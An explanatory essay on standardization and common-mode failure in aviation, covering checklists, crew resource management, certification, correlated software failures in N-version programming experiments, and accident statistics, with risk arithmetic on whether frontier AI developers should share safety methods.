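# Industry-wide standards and shared failures in aviation, and what they suggest for AI safety

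## How airlines came to share procedures, training, rules and designs

Standardization in aviation means that many airlines adopt the same procedures, training, equipment, rules or designs. A pilot who changes employer finds familiar checklists, and dozens of competing airlines may fly the same model of aircraft. In any dangerous industry, spreading one good practice to everyone may improve safety, but it may also expose everyone to the same mistake.

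Aviation offers evidence for both answers. Fatal accidents per million flights fell a long way while airlines grew more alike, and so did the rate of hull losses, which are accidents that destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair. But every airline that bought the Boeing 737 MAX also got MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down without pilot input.

The question of whether to share methods arises for artificial intelligence because only a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies can adopt common methods for training, testing and monitoring their models, or each can keep its own and accept that some will be worse than others. If they share methods, a good one soon protects the users of all their models, but a blind spot in it affects all those models too.

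Airlines share procedures, training, rules (with the audits that check them), and aircraft designs and parts. The evidence about each takes a different form. Researchers can test crews in a simulator before and after a course, or compare airlines that passed an audit with airlines that never took one. Nobody can run such a trial on an aircraft design, and most knowledge of shared design faults comes from accident investigations.

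### Procedures: the checklist

On 30 October 1935 the Boeing Model 299, a four-engined prototype bomber, stalled just after take-off from Wright Field in Ohio and burned. Two of the men aboard died of their injuries: Major Ployer Hill, the Army pilot, who had never flown the aircraft before, and Leslie Tower, Boeing's chief test pilot. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935) reports the investigating board's conclusion that the aircraft took off with a lock still holding its elevator, the tail surface that controls pitch, in a slightly nose-up position. The pilots would hardly have noticed this on the runway, but in the air the force on the elevator grew with the square of the speed and raised the nose until the wings stalled. Pushing the control column forward moved only the small trim tabs on the elevator, and this pitched the nose up further.

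Later retellings tend to call this pilot error. Schamel, for example, writes in *How the Pilot's Checklist Came About* that Hill neglected to release the lock. The board was more careful and left open three possibilities: nobody tried to unlock the controls, the pilot pressed the handle only part of the way, or the mechanism stuck, although it had no history of doing so. In any of these cases, moving the controls through their range before take-off would probably have revealed the problem, but a busy pilot can easily forget to do this.

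The Army still ordered thirteen more aircraft for testing. Twelve went to a bomber group in Virginia where, according to Schamel, commanders warned the crews that one more accident would end the project. The pilots wrote four checklists, to be used for take-off, in flight, before landing and after landing. Checklists for other crew members and other Army aircraft followed.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) traces detailed written inspection routines to an Army flying school in 1915 and a British squadron in 1918. But air forces expected pilots to memorize them, and the Royal Air Force still did in 1937. After the Model 299, crews increasingly had the list on paper in the cockpit. Either one crew member calls out each item and another replies with the action or status, or the crew sets up the aircraft from memory and then reads the list to catch omissions. Every certified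 aircraft must now have an approved checklist within easy reach.

### Training: crew resource management

A checklist is not much help if crew members notice a danger but don't communicate it clearly. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people aboard, was approaching Portland, Oregon. A corroded part let the right main landing gear fall free, and the cockpit lights did not confirm that the gear had locked. The captain held at 5,000 feet to investigate. *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, a case study by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the fuel then aboard as about 13,300 pounds and the burn rate as about 220 pounds a minute. The crew had roughly an hour of fuel and used all of it. The engines stopped, and the aircraft crashed in a suburb about six miles from the airport, killing ten people.

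The crew had working fuel gauges. About 38 minutes into the hold, the flight engineer said another fifteen minutes would leave them low on fuel, and the first officer made several indirect comments. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to these warnings. Its report, NTSB (1979), adds that the other two contributed by either not grasping the danger or not conveying it. The investigators saw a recurring problem, "a breakdown in cockpit management and teamwork". They reasoned that a captain's standing can pressure junior crew into silence, which the captain may then mistake for agreement. They asked the FAA to have its inspectors urge airlines to adopt a new kind of training, which would teach participative management to captains and assertiveness to everyone else in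 the cockpit.

That training got its name in the same year. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) traces it to a 1979 NASA workshop, where researchers reported that the human errors in most air crashes were failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. The workshop called the training cockpit resource management, which later became crew resource management (CRM). It teaches crews to communicate, share work and challenge each other's errors. United started the first comprehensive US programme in 1981. The programme borrowed heavily from a corporate course called the Managerial Grid, and pilots diagnosed their own managerial style in seminars. Some pilots complained that the early courses were "charm school". The Dutch airline KLM had begun its own human-factors training in the late 1970s, based on separate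 European research.

Other airlines copied the idea before any rule required it. Helmreich and colleagues write that by the time of a second NASA workshop in 1986, a growing number of carriers around the world had their own courses. *The Transformation of CRM-based Training and it Effects on Aviation Safety*, by Rudari, Spence and colleagues, dates the FAA's guidance to 1989. In 1990 the FAA opened a voluntary scheme that gave airlines more freedom in how they trained pilots if they taught CRM. The agency later made CRM training compulsory for all US carriers.

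### Rules and audits

American aviation came under federal rules partly because the industry asked for them. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, companies with commercial interests in flying pressed the government for safety standards at a time when anyone could fly almost anything. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. By the end of that year, the first regulations required licences for aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce and for their pilots and mechanics.

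Airlines that fly between countries need those countries' rules to match. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), according to *How ICAO works*, a guide from the air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA. Article 37 of the convention lets ICAO set standards, and an ICAO assembly paper gives the aim as "the highest practicable degree of uniformity". ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, in 19 annexes to the convention and six sets of procedures. A new standard or recommended practice typically takes about two years to adopt.

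National regulators, not ICAO, write the rules that bind airlines. They may depart from an ICAO standard, but Article 38 then requires their government to notify ICAO immediately, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. Governments have no such duty for recommended practices. National rules therefore differ in places, and only some of the differences are on record.

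ICAO audits how well governments oversee safety. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), a common audit of how airlines manage and run their operations.

### Aircraft designs and parts

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design, and it covers every aircraft built to that design. The US government issued its first on 29 March 1927, for a three-seat open biplane called the Buhl Airster. By mid-January 1930 it had issued 287, according to the FAA history *William P MacCracken Jr*. The approval includes all component parts, as FAA's *How it Works* (2026) explains, and follows flight tests and inspections of prototypes. Once the manufacturer has shown that copies will match the approved design, a separate production certificate authorizes it to build them. The manufacturer must also finish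 the flight manual before the design is approved, so every buyer gets the same operating instructions with the aircraft.

In delegated certification, a manufacturer's own staff check compliance on the regulator's behalf. Under US regulations, these staff form a unit inside the company that works under the FAA's general supervision (eCFR, *Organization Designation Authorization*, 2005). Delegation to whole companies began in the 1950s, when the government lacked the resources to keep up with a fast-growing industry, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005).

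An airline can rewrite a training course it dislikes, but it can't redesign a wing, so a flaw missed when the design is approved is present in every aircraft built to that design.

### Common-mode failure

A three-engine airliner can keep flying after one engine fails. On 5 May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 with 172 people aboard lost all three on a flight from Miami to Nassau. According to NTSB's *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, the crew shut down one engine after its oil pressure warning came on, and the captain turned back. The same warning then appeared for the other two engines, which failed about five minutes apart. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the first engine and landed using that engine, with nobody hurt.

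The three engines failed together because mechanics had left the O-ring seals off the same oil-system part on each one. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* adds that supervisors had repeatedly failed to enforce the installation procedure.

This was a common-mode failure, which is the failure of several units, safeguards or organizations through one shared cause. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets technical standards, calls this a common-cause failure and notes that the potential for it makes redundancy less effective. An ISO definition in IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures* applies "common mode" to items that fail in the same way, even from different causes. The definition used here requires a shared cause because that is what matters when judging standardization.

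Failures can look alike without sharing a cause. If two airlines each lose an engine in the same week, one to a bird and the other to a worn fuel pump, both failures might fall in the same column of a table, but keeping birds away would have prevented only the first. A fair test of a shared cause is whether removing it would have prevented both failures.

Real cases can be harder to sort. In December 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became absorbed in a landing-gear light and let their aircraft descend into the Florida Everglades, killing 101 people. The crash strongly resembles United 173, though the hardware faults were unrelated. Eastern's L-1011 had an indicator problem and United's DC-8 had a corroded cylinder, so no repair to one fleet would have helped the other. But the crews' failures probably shared a cause in the way airlines taught people to behave around a captain.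 The FAA describes a strict chain of command as the norm in cockpits of the time and names both crashes as catalysts for CRM.

One protection against failure is defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. NTSB saw the United crew in roughly this way, with the first officer and flight engineer providing redundancy. Another protection is design diversity, the deliberate use of differently built systems or methods so that they are less likely to fail together. Maintenance planners have a cheaper way to keep a mechanic's mistake from affecting more than one engine. For aircraft on extended operations, which take them far from a suitable airport, FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations* advises airlines never to schedule routine jobs such as oil-filter changes on several similar parts in one visit.

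### From one accident to every operator

A lesson usually starts with an investigation under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, an article in ICAO's magazine Uniting Aviation, explains that the sole purpose is to prevent further accidents and that investigators do not apportion blame or liability. A country whose citizens were among the victims can appoint an expert, who receives the final report and its safety recommendations. If the report is not ready within twelve months, the investigating country must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident with any safety issues found so far, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a summary from the international pilots' federation IFALPA.

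A recommendation is not binding until a regulator acts on it. For a fault in the aircraft, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair, restrict or ground an aircraft type. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* describes the American process, in which a review board decides whether an unsafe condition exists and the agency typically publishes a proposal before the final order. A foreign regulator's findings about an aircraft built in its own country can start the same process. Airlines then carry out the work and revise their manuals and training if the order changes how crews must fly.

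Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues a directive when a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. The second requirement addresses common-mode failure. Regulators presume that a fault in one copy may well be present in the rest, and because the copies are alike, one instruction can correct them all. An operator that ignores the directive breaks the law on every flight. It may propose a different fix but needs the FAA's approval to use it.

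This system did not prevent the landing-gear failure on United 173. In July 1967, more than eleven years before the crash, the manufacturer wrote to all DC-8 operators about fractured threads in landing-gear cylinders of the kind that later failed, and in 1968 it issued a bulletin on replacement parts. United had been inspecting its cylinders with gamma rays since 1973 and had last checked this aircraft's in April 1977, but corrosion still caused the cylinder to pull apart.

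After the crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to alert crews to new fuel gauges that United was fitting across its DC-8 fleet. Pilots had to multiply the reading for each tank by 100 and the reading on the similar-looking total gauge by 1,000. Any crew with the new gauges could have misread them, though the investigators did not find that a misreading had caused the accident.

The FAA issued no airworthiness directive. The main problem was how three people had talked to each other, which an order to inspect or repair the DC-8 could not have fixed. The lesson spread instead through a recommendation, a workshop, one airline's voluntary course and a good deal of imitation. It took more than a decade to become a requirement for every US airline.

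## When sharing a practice lowers risk and when it raises it: models and software experiments

Whether a better practice is worth the risk of a shared mistake depends on how failures turn into harm.

Suppose a hundred airlines each have a 1% chance of a fatal crash in a given year, so there is one crash a year on average. If the crashes are independent, meaning that one airline's crash doesn't change the others' chances, the chance of at least one crash in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the chance that all hundred airlines crash in the same year is negligible. Now suppose the whole risk comes from one shared fault, so that in any year either every airline crashes or none does. There is still one crash a year on average, because a hundred crashes happen about once a century. But the chance of at least one crash in a year falls to 1%, which is now also the chance that all hundred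 airlines crash.

### Three ways for failures to turn into harm

The expected number of deaths in crashes is the sum of the expected deaths at each airline, whether or not the crashes are correlated (tend to happen together). Correlation can still be a problem in itself, since an industry that survives one crash every year might not survive a hundred at once. But if the aim is to minimize deaths over the long run, a shared practice is worth adopting whenever it lowers the average risk per flight.

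Some harms need only one failure. If a single company's loss of control over an AI system would be a catastrophe for everyone, what matters is the chance that at least one company loses control. For two companies, A and B, this is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If each company's own risk stays the same, correlation raises the chance that both fail, P(A and B), and therefore lowers the chance that at least one fails. This follows from counting two simultaneous catastrophes as no worse than one.

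Other harms, including those that defence in depth is meant to prevent, occur only if every safeguard fails. For example, a twin-engine airliner loses all thrust only if both engines stop. The probability of that is P(A and B), which is higher when the engine failures are correlated.

### Ten developers and one common fault

In practice a shared method usually changes each developer's own risk as well as the correlation. Suppose ten AI developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. Now suppose they all adopt a better practice that halves the independent risk to 1% but contains a common fault, with a 0.5% chance of making all ten fail. The chance of at least one catastrophe becomes

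1 − (1 − 0.005) × 0.99¹⁰ = 10.0%

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the arithmetic shows how large a common fault would have to be before sharing a practice became a mistake.

| | Separate practices | Shared practice | Sharing loses if the common fault is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer fails | 18.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Average number of developers that fail | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.0% |
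| Chance that five or more fail | 0.00007% | 0.5% | 0.00007% |
| Chance that all ten fail | about 10⁻¹⁵% | 0.5% | about 10⁻¹⁵% |

If one catastrophe is as bad as ten, sharing is clearly better. The benefit would disappear only if the probability of the common fault reached about 9.7%, nearly twenty times the assumed value. Each developer's own risk would then be more than 10%, five times its level with separate practices. If ten catastrophes are ten times as bad as one, the developers should stop sharing once the probability of the common fault exceeds about 1%.

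The chance that all ten fail together rises from practically nothing to one in 200. This matters if recovery depends on some developers being unaffected. After an accident at one company, the others could supply working systems, help find the cause, or lend models they still trust for containing the damage. They can't do this if their own systems have the same fault. Likewise, an airline that must ground one aircraft type can carry some of its passengers on another, unless both types have the fault.

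The example also assumes that the shared practice is better than what it replaces. If the independent risk stayed at 2%, adding any common fault would make every number in the table worse.

Separate developers may not fail independently. They might hire from the same universities, read the same papers and find the same problems hard. The figures for separate practices would then understate the chance that many developers fail together, and sharing a practice would raise that chance by less than the table suggests. Software engineers have studied this possibility for decades because they hoped to build reliable systems from programs written by separate teams.

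### Why adding safeguards soon stops helping

Suppose a plant has three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time when needed. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times (0.01³). Engineers rarely believe such a number, because the safeguards may share a maintenance crew, power supply or manufacturer.

A simple correction is the beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines β as the share of a component's failures due to a common cause, such as vibration, contaminants, miscalibration or poor maintenance. If each safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that all n of them fail is approximately

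βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Here βp is the chance that the shared cause disables every safeguard, and ((1 − β)p)ⁿ is the chance that they all fail separately. With p = 0.01, β = 0.1 and n = 3, the result is about 0.001. That is a thousand times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently, even though the shared cause accounts for only one in ten of each safeguard's failures.

The formula also shows when to stop adding safeguards. A second one reduces the risk from 1% to about 0.108%, a third only to 0.100%, and a fourth makes almost no difference, because the risk can't fall below βp however many similar safeguards are added. Halving β would nearly halve the remaining risk. On the Eastern Air Lines L-1011 that lost all three engines because O-rings were missing, a fourth engine serviced in the same way would probably have failed too.

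β is hard to estimate without failure records. For components that many plants use, engineers can count how often several failed together. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989), a guide for the US nuclear regulator, sets out the beta factor and related models. The beta factor model treats a common cause as disabling every component at once, but real causes often disable only some, so nuclear risk assessments now mostly use more detailed models. A new kind of safeguard has no record of joint failures, which is a problem for anyone who wants to combine several AI alignment methods, because their weaknesses may overlap.

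### Hard inputs make separate programs fail together

Hardware often fails because it wears out, and two copies of a pump rarely wear out at the same time. Software doesn't wear out, but a program that fails on some input will fail again whenever the same conditions recur, and so will every identical copy. Extra copies therefore give little protection against a design fault.

In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Supporters expected separate teams to make different mistakes. If they did, and each of three versions failed once in a thousand runs, a wrong answer would almost never win the vote.

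Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work is not enough. Their model starts from the difficulty of each input x, written θ(x), which is the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. Once x is fixed, two teams that work separately do fail independently, and the chance that both fail is θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come next. The chance that both programs fail on a random input is the average of θ², which is

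E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so two programs that failed independently would fail together at a rate of E[θ]². The variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. Programs from separate teams therefore fail together more often than independent programs would, unless every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for any real problem.

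*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which a program faces five possible inputs. One of them arrives 99% of the time, and every team's program handles it correctly. The other four are rare, and the chance of failure on them ranges from 10% to 70%. A single program fails on 0.58% of all inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.0034% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. When one program fails, the input must be one of the four rare ones, so the other program has a 64% chance of failing too, and adding it removes only about a third of the failures.

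The same reasoning applies to organizations. Ten companies that never exchange a document may all be weakest on the same hard problems, so keeping their methods secret from each other doesn't make their failures independent.

### Different methods can do better

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail is

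E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, a pair of programs is safer than it would be if the programs failed independently.

Suppose that half of all inputs involve geometry and half involve timing. Programs written with method A fail on 2% of geometry inputs and never on timing inputs, while programs written with method B fail on 2% of timing inputs and never on geometry inputs. Every program therefore fails on 1% of inputs overall. Two A programs fail together on 0.02% of inputs, twice the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent, while an A program and a B program never fail together.

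Real methods are unlikely to be so convenient. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental programs, and Littlewood and colleagues report that it was positive in one and negative in the other. The negative result came from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers seeded errors into programs. The experiment needed 13 programs written with one method and 29 with the other, more than any ordinary project would pay for. Negative covariance is possible, but an engineer can't assume it for a new system.

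Using different methods can also raise risk if one of them is worse. If method A fails on 1% of every kind of input and method B on 5%, two A programs fail together on 0.01% of inputs, while an A program and a B program do so on 0.05%. Replacing one A program with a B program therefore makes joint failure five times as likely. An industry that kept some poor practices for the sake of variety could likewise become less safe.

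Littlewood and colleagues note that when a system takes the majority answer of three programs, diverse programs can do worse than identical copies, because the system fails whenever any two programs fail. As an artificial example, suppose each program fails on 1% of inputs. Identical copies all fail on the same 1%, so the system also fails on 1%. If instead each pair of programs fails together on a different 0.5% of inputs, each program still fails on 1%, but the system fails on 1.5%.

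### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, a task that came from an aerospace company. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The test cases were different for each program so that they would not filter out shared mistakes.

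The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. The difference was about a hundred standard deviations, too large to plausibly be due to chance. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

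Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true on paper but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. The shared failures included programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as others. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

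Still, voting helped a good deal. In a later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs with a majority vote. That is roughly an eighteenfold improvement, though the individual failure rates imply that independent programs would have achieved about 0.000001. These are also averages, and according to Littlewood and colleagues, some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

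The result started a long quarrel. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Their own study produced six programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

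Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was irrelevant because a voter compares outputs. In their own experiment, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes made both fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not reported how often its programs failed together, so it could not show that they failed independently. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

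Knight and Leveson seem to have had the stronger case. The main evidence is a later NASA experiment in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to the one the critics recommended. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the research team, which again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs still reduced the average failure rate thirtyfold, from 0.006 to 0.0002.

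Neither experiment settles how much diversity helps in industry. The programmers were students and the programs were short, averaging 554 lines in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other applications. They concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming the versions fail independently, but they did not conclude that the technique was useless.

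### How Airbus and Boeing chose

Aircraft makers have a strong reason to want to assume that programs fail independently. Regulators expect the probability of a catastrophic flight-control failure to be about one in a billion per flight hour. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in an average of 10,000 hours between failures takes about 46,000 hours of failure-free testing. By the same rule, confidence in a rate of one in a billion would take 4.6 billion hours, or more than 500,000 years. If two programs failed independently, engineers could test each to a modest level and multiply their failure probabilities. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates either.

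Airbus uses different designs anyway. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical signals that move the control surfaces. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, describe how the company builds these computers. Each one has a command channel, which controls a surface, and a monitoring channel with different software, which checks it. If the two disagree by too much, the computer cuts its own outputs and another takes over. (MCAS on the 737 MAX, by contrast, acted on the reading of a single sensor.)

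Airbus also fits two types of computer. On the A380, the primary and secondary computers have different processors, software and software-generation tools. The secondary computers leave out functions such as some automatic protections against dangerous manoeuvres, and the engineers regard them as more robust because they are simpler.

For a time Airbus could leave part of this variety to chance, because two design teams would usually pick different electronic components. As the number of suppliers shrank, the teams became more likely to choose the same part without knowing it, so they now communicate more and agree in advance to choose different ones.

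Traverse and colleagues, who worked for Airbus, describe two cases in which every computer of one type stopped working and the other type kept the flight-control system available. An A320 lost both computers of one type when the air conditioning failed and the equipment overheated, because a batch of those computers contained a component that could not withstand the specified temperatures. On an A340, an unusual hardware failure in one component temporarily disabled all three primary computers.

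Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777, although it used different processors. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing reasoned that separate teams would have to limit their conversations with the engineers who wrote the requirements. Those conversations are an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements. This is a serious objection to N-version programming, because a mistake in the specification reaches every version written from it. Isolating the teams may prevent some shared coding errors but let through more shared specification errors.

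Neither company's record shows that it chose better, because both designs are so reliable that a difference between them would be very hard to detect. Littlewood and colleagues add that Airbus used the diverse software as an additional source of confidence and did not depend on it for certification.

### All three primary computers at Taipei

On 14 June 2020, a China Airlines A330 with 87 people aboard landed at Taipei's Songshan airport, and all three of its primary flight computers shut down almost simultaneously at touchdown. According to the Aviation Safety Network's accident database, the spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft), the automatic brakes and both thrust reversers failed to operate. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Nobody was hurt.

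Taiwan's investigators traced the shutdown to the comparison between each computer's command and monitoring channels, which had drifted slightly out of step. The pilot was pressing the rudder pedals as the software switched from its flight rules to its ground rules, and the channels' rudder commands differed by more than the permitted amount. The first computer shut itself down and handed control to the second, which shut down for the same reason, as did the third.

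In terms of the beta-factor model, the three computers had almost no independent protection against this fault because they shared a design, encountered the same conditions within moments of each other and applied the same threshold. The monitoring that normally protects the aircraft from a faulty computer disabled all three. The secondary computers did not provide the missing braking functions, but the crew could still stop the aircraft because the brake pedals worked without a primary computer.

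The common design also made it easy to warn everyone who might be affected. FlightGlobal reported that Taiwan's aviation regulator issued a safety bulletin on 24 June, ten days after the landing and before investigators knew the cause. The bulletin advised A330 operators to consider how a wet runway affects braking. If every airline had flown a differently designed aircraft, fewer of them could have had this failure, but each would have had to discover its own faults.

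### What diversity costs and what it has bought

Littlewood and colleagues explain that coding costs rise in proportion to the number of versions, but other costs do not. The customer writes the requirements once, though with more care, because any ambiguity will make the versions disagree. Testing can become cheaper, since engineers can run the versions against each other and look for differences, but this doesn't reveal mistakes that all the versions share. Knight and Leveson cite a comparison by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was also unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

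Adding a separately written version of a program reduces failures, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently. In one experiment with professional programmers, a second version masked about 70% of the main version's failures. That may be worth twice the price, because a single program becomes harder to improve as it gets better. In a study of large IBM systems, a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so removing one of them does almost nothing for reliability.

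By 2001 several railways and aircraft makers had used diverse software in critical systems, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure in those systems caused by a software design fault. They considered this only weak evidence for diversity, because the companies also took great care over each version. Nobody had published enough data to show whether spending the same money on a single version would have worked as well.

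A cheaper method is to run the same design under slightly different conditions. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of the same software on machines that were not exactly synchronized. The second copy survived 82% of the software faults that stopped the first, because many faults appear only when a program is in a particular state. A shared fault harms only the users who meet the conditions that trigger it, so a shared design is most dangerous when all users meet those conditions at once, as the three computers did at Taipei.

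Cost has kept N-version programming rare outside safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun to experiment with multiple versions again. But if the same language model writes every version, the versions are likely to fail on the same hard inputs, as the programs in Eckhardt and Lee's model do. Using several language models might help if their weaknesses differ, but this would need testing on programs those models wrote.

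## What accident statistics show about standardization

One passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who studies air safety, and Jan Reig Torra calculated these figures in a 2024 paper. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* lists the figures for the periods in between.

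| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk roughly halved every decade while airlines were adopting common crew training, audits and aircraft. But engines, airports, weather forecasts and air traffic control changed in the same years. Barnett suggests several causes, including collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators, but mainly measures the trend and doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed. The decline continued for five decades, so no single reform is likely to have caused most of it.

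### What the different measures count

Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, found no consensus on how to measure the risk of flying, and noted that even the Wall Street Journal had switched between fatal accidents per departure and per flight hour. The choice matters because both of those rates count a crash that kills two of 200 people the same as one that kills all 200. Barnett prefers deaths per boarding because the obvious question for passengers is how likely they are to die on a flight. He also counts deliberate attacks, which the aircraft manufacturers leave out.

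Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate for large Western-built jets was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before, while the rate of all accidents was 35% lower. Accidents became less frequent, and a smaller share of them were fatal. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* covers a similar fleet and counts three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights in 2025, or 0.09 per million.

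IATA also includes turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines. It counted one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. IATA's rate for all accidents probably understates the improvement. IATA classes any event that causes more than $1 million in damage as an accident, and it has not raised this threshold for inflation since 2005, so it now counts milder events.

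On 12 June 2025, Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Boeing and Airbus leave the crash out of their accident statistics because they exclude accidents of unknown cause, and the investigation was still open when they published in 2026. Boeing counts 67 deaths on board for 2025, while IATA, which includes the crash, counts 394. Of the 327 additional deaths, 241 were on Air India 171 and 86 were in turboprops.

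The rule makes sense for a report that sorts accidents by cause, but it makes the latest year look safer than it was. The correction can take years. EgyptAir Flight 804 crashed in 2016, but Boeing added it only recently, after an ICAO study group changed its category from unknown to fire.

### Newer aircraft as a rival explanation

Airbus divides jets into four generations. The first two, from 1952 and 1964, had cockpit dials and fairly simple autopilots. The third, from 1980, brought electronic displays and computers that manage navigation. The fourth began with the Airbus A320 in 1988 and uses fly-by-wire controls with flight-envelope protection, in which computers limit commands that would stall the aircraft or tip it too far.

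Over the past ten years, third-generation aircraft had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and fourth-generation aircraft had 0.04. Airbus also compares the generations by type of accident, using records since 1958. The rate of fatal terrain collisions, in which a crew flies a controllable aircraft into the ground or water, fell by 87% from the second generation to the third. The rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight fell by 91% from the third to the fourth. If design caused all of these differences, newer aircraft would explain a large part of the long-run trend, and less of it would be due to shared procedures and training.

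Airbus has an interest in that conclusion. Its aircraft made 79% of all fourth-generation flights in 2025, and Airbus places every version of Boeing's best-selling 737 in an older generation. In its report, Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture.

The ten-year comparison covers the same years for both generations, but the aircraft differ in airline, route and age. In 2025, all three fatal accidents that Airbus counted involved third-generation jets. Two were cargo aircraft, 32 and 34 years old, and the third was a regional jet that collided with an army helicopter near Washington. Flight-envelope protection would probably not have prevented the collision. Airbus left out one fatal accident, Air India 171, which involved a fourth-generation jet.

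Boeing's table of accident rates by aircraft type allows a narrower comparison. The figures below cover each type's whole time in service.

| Aircraft | Airbus's generation | Fatal hull losses per million flights | All hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 2 | 0.87 | 1.76 |
| 737-300 to -500 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
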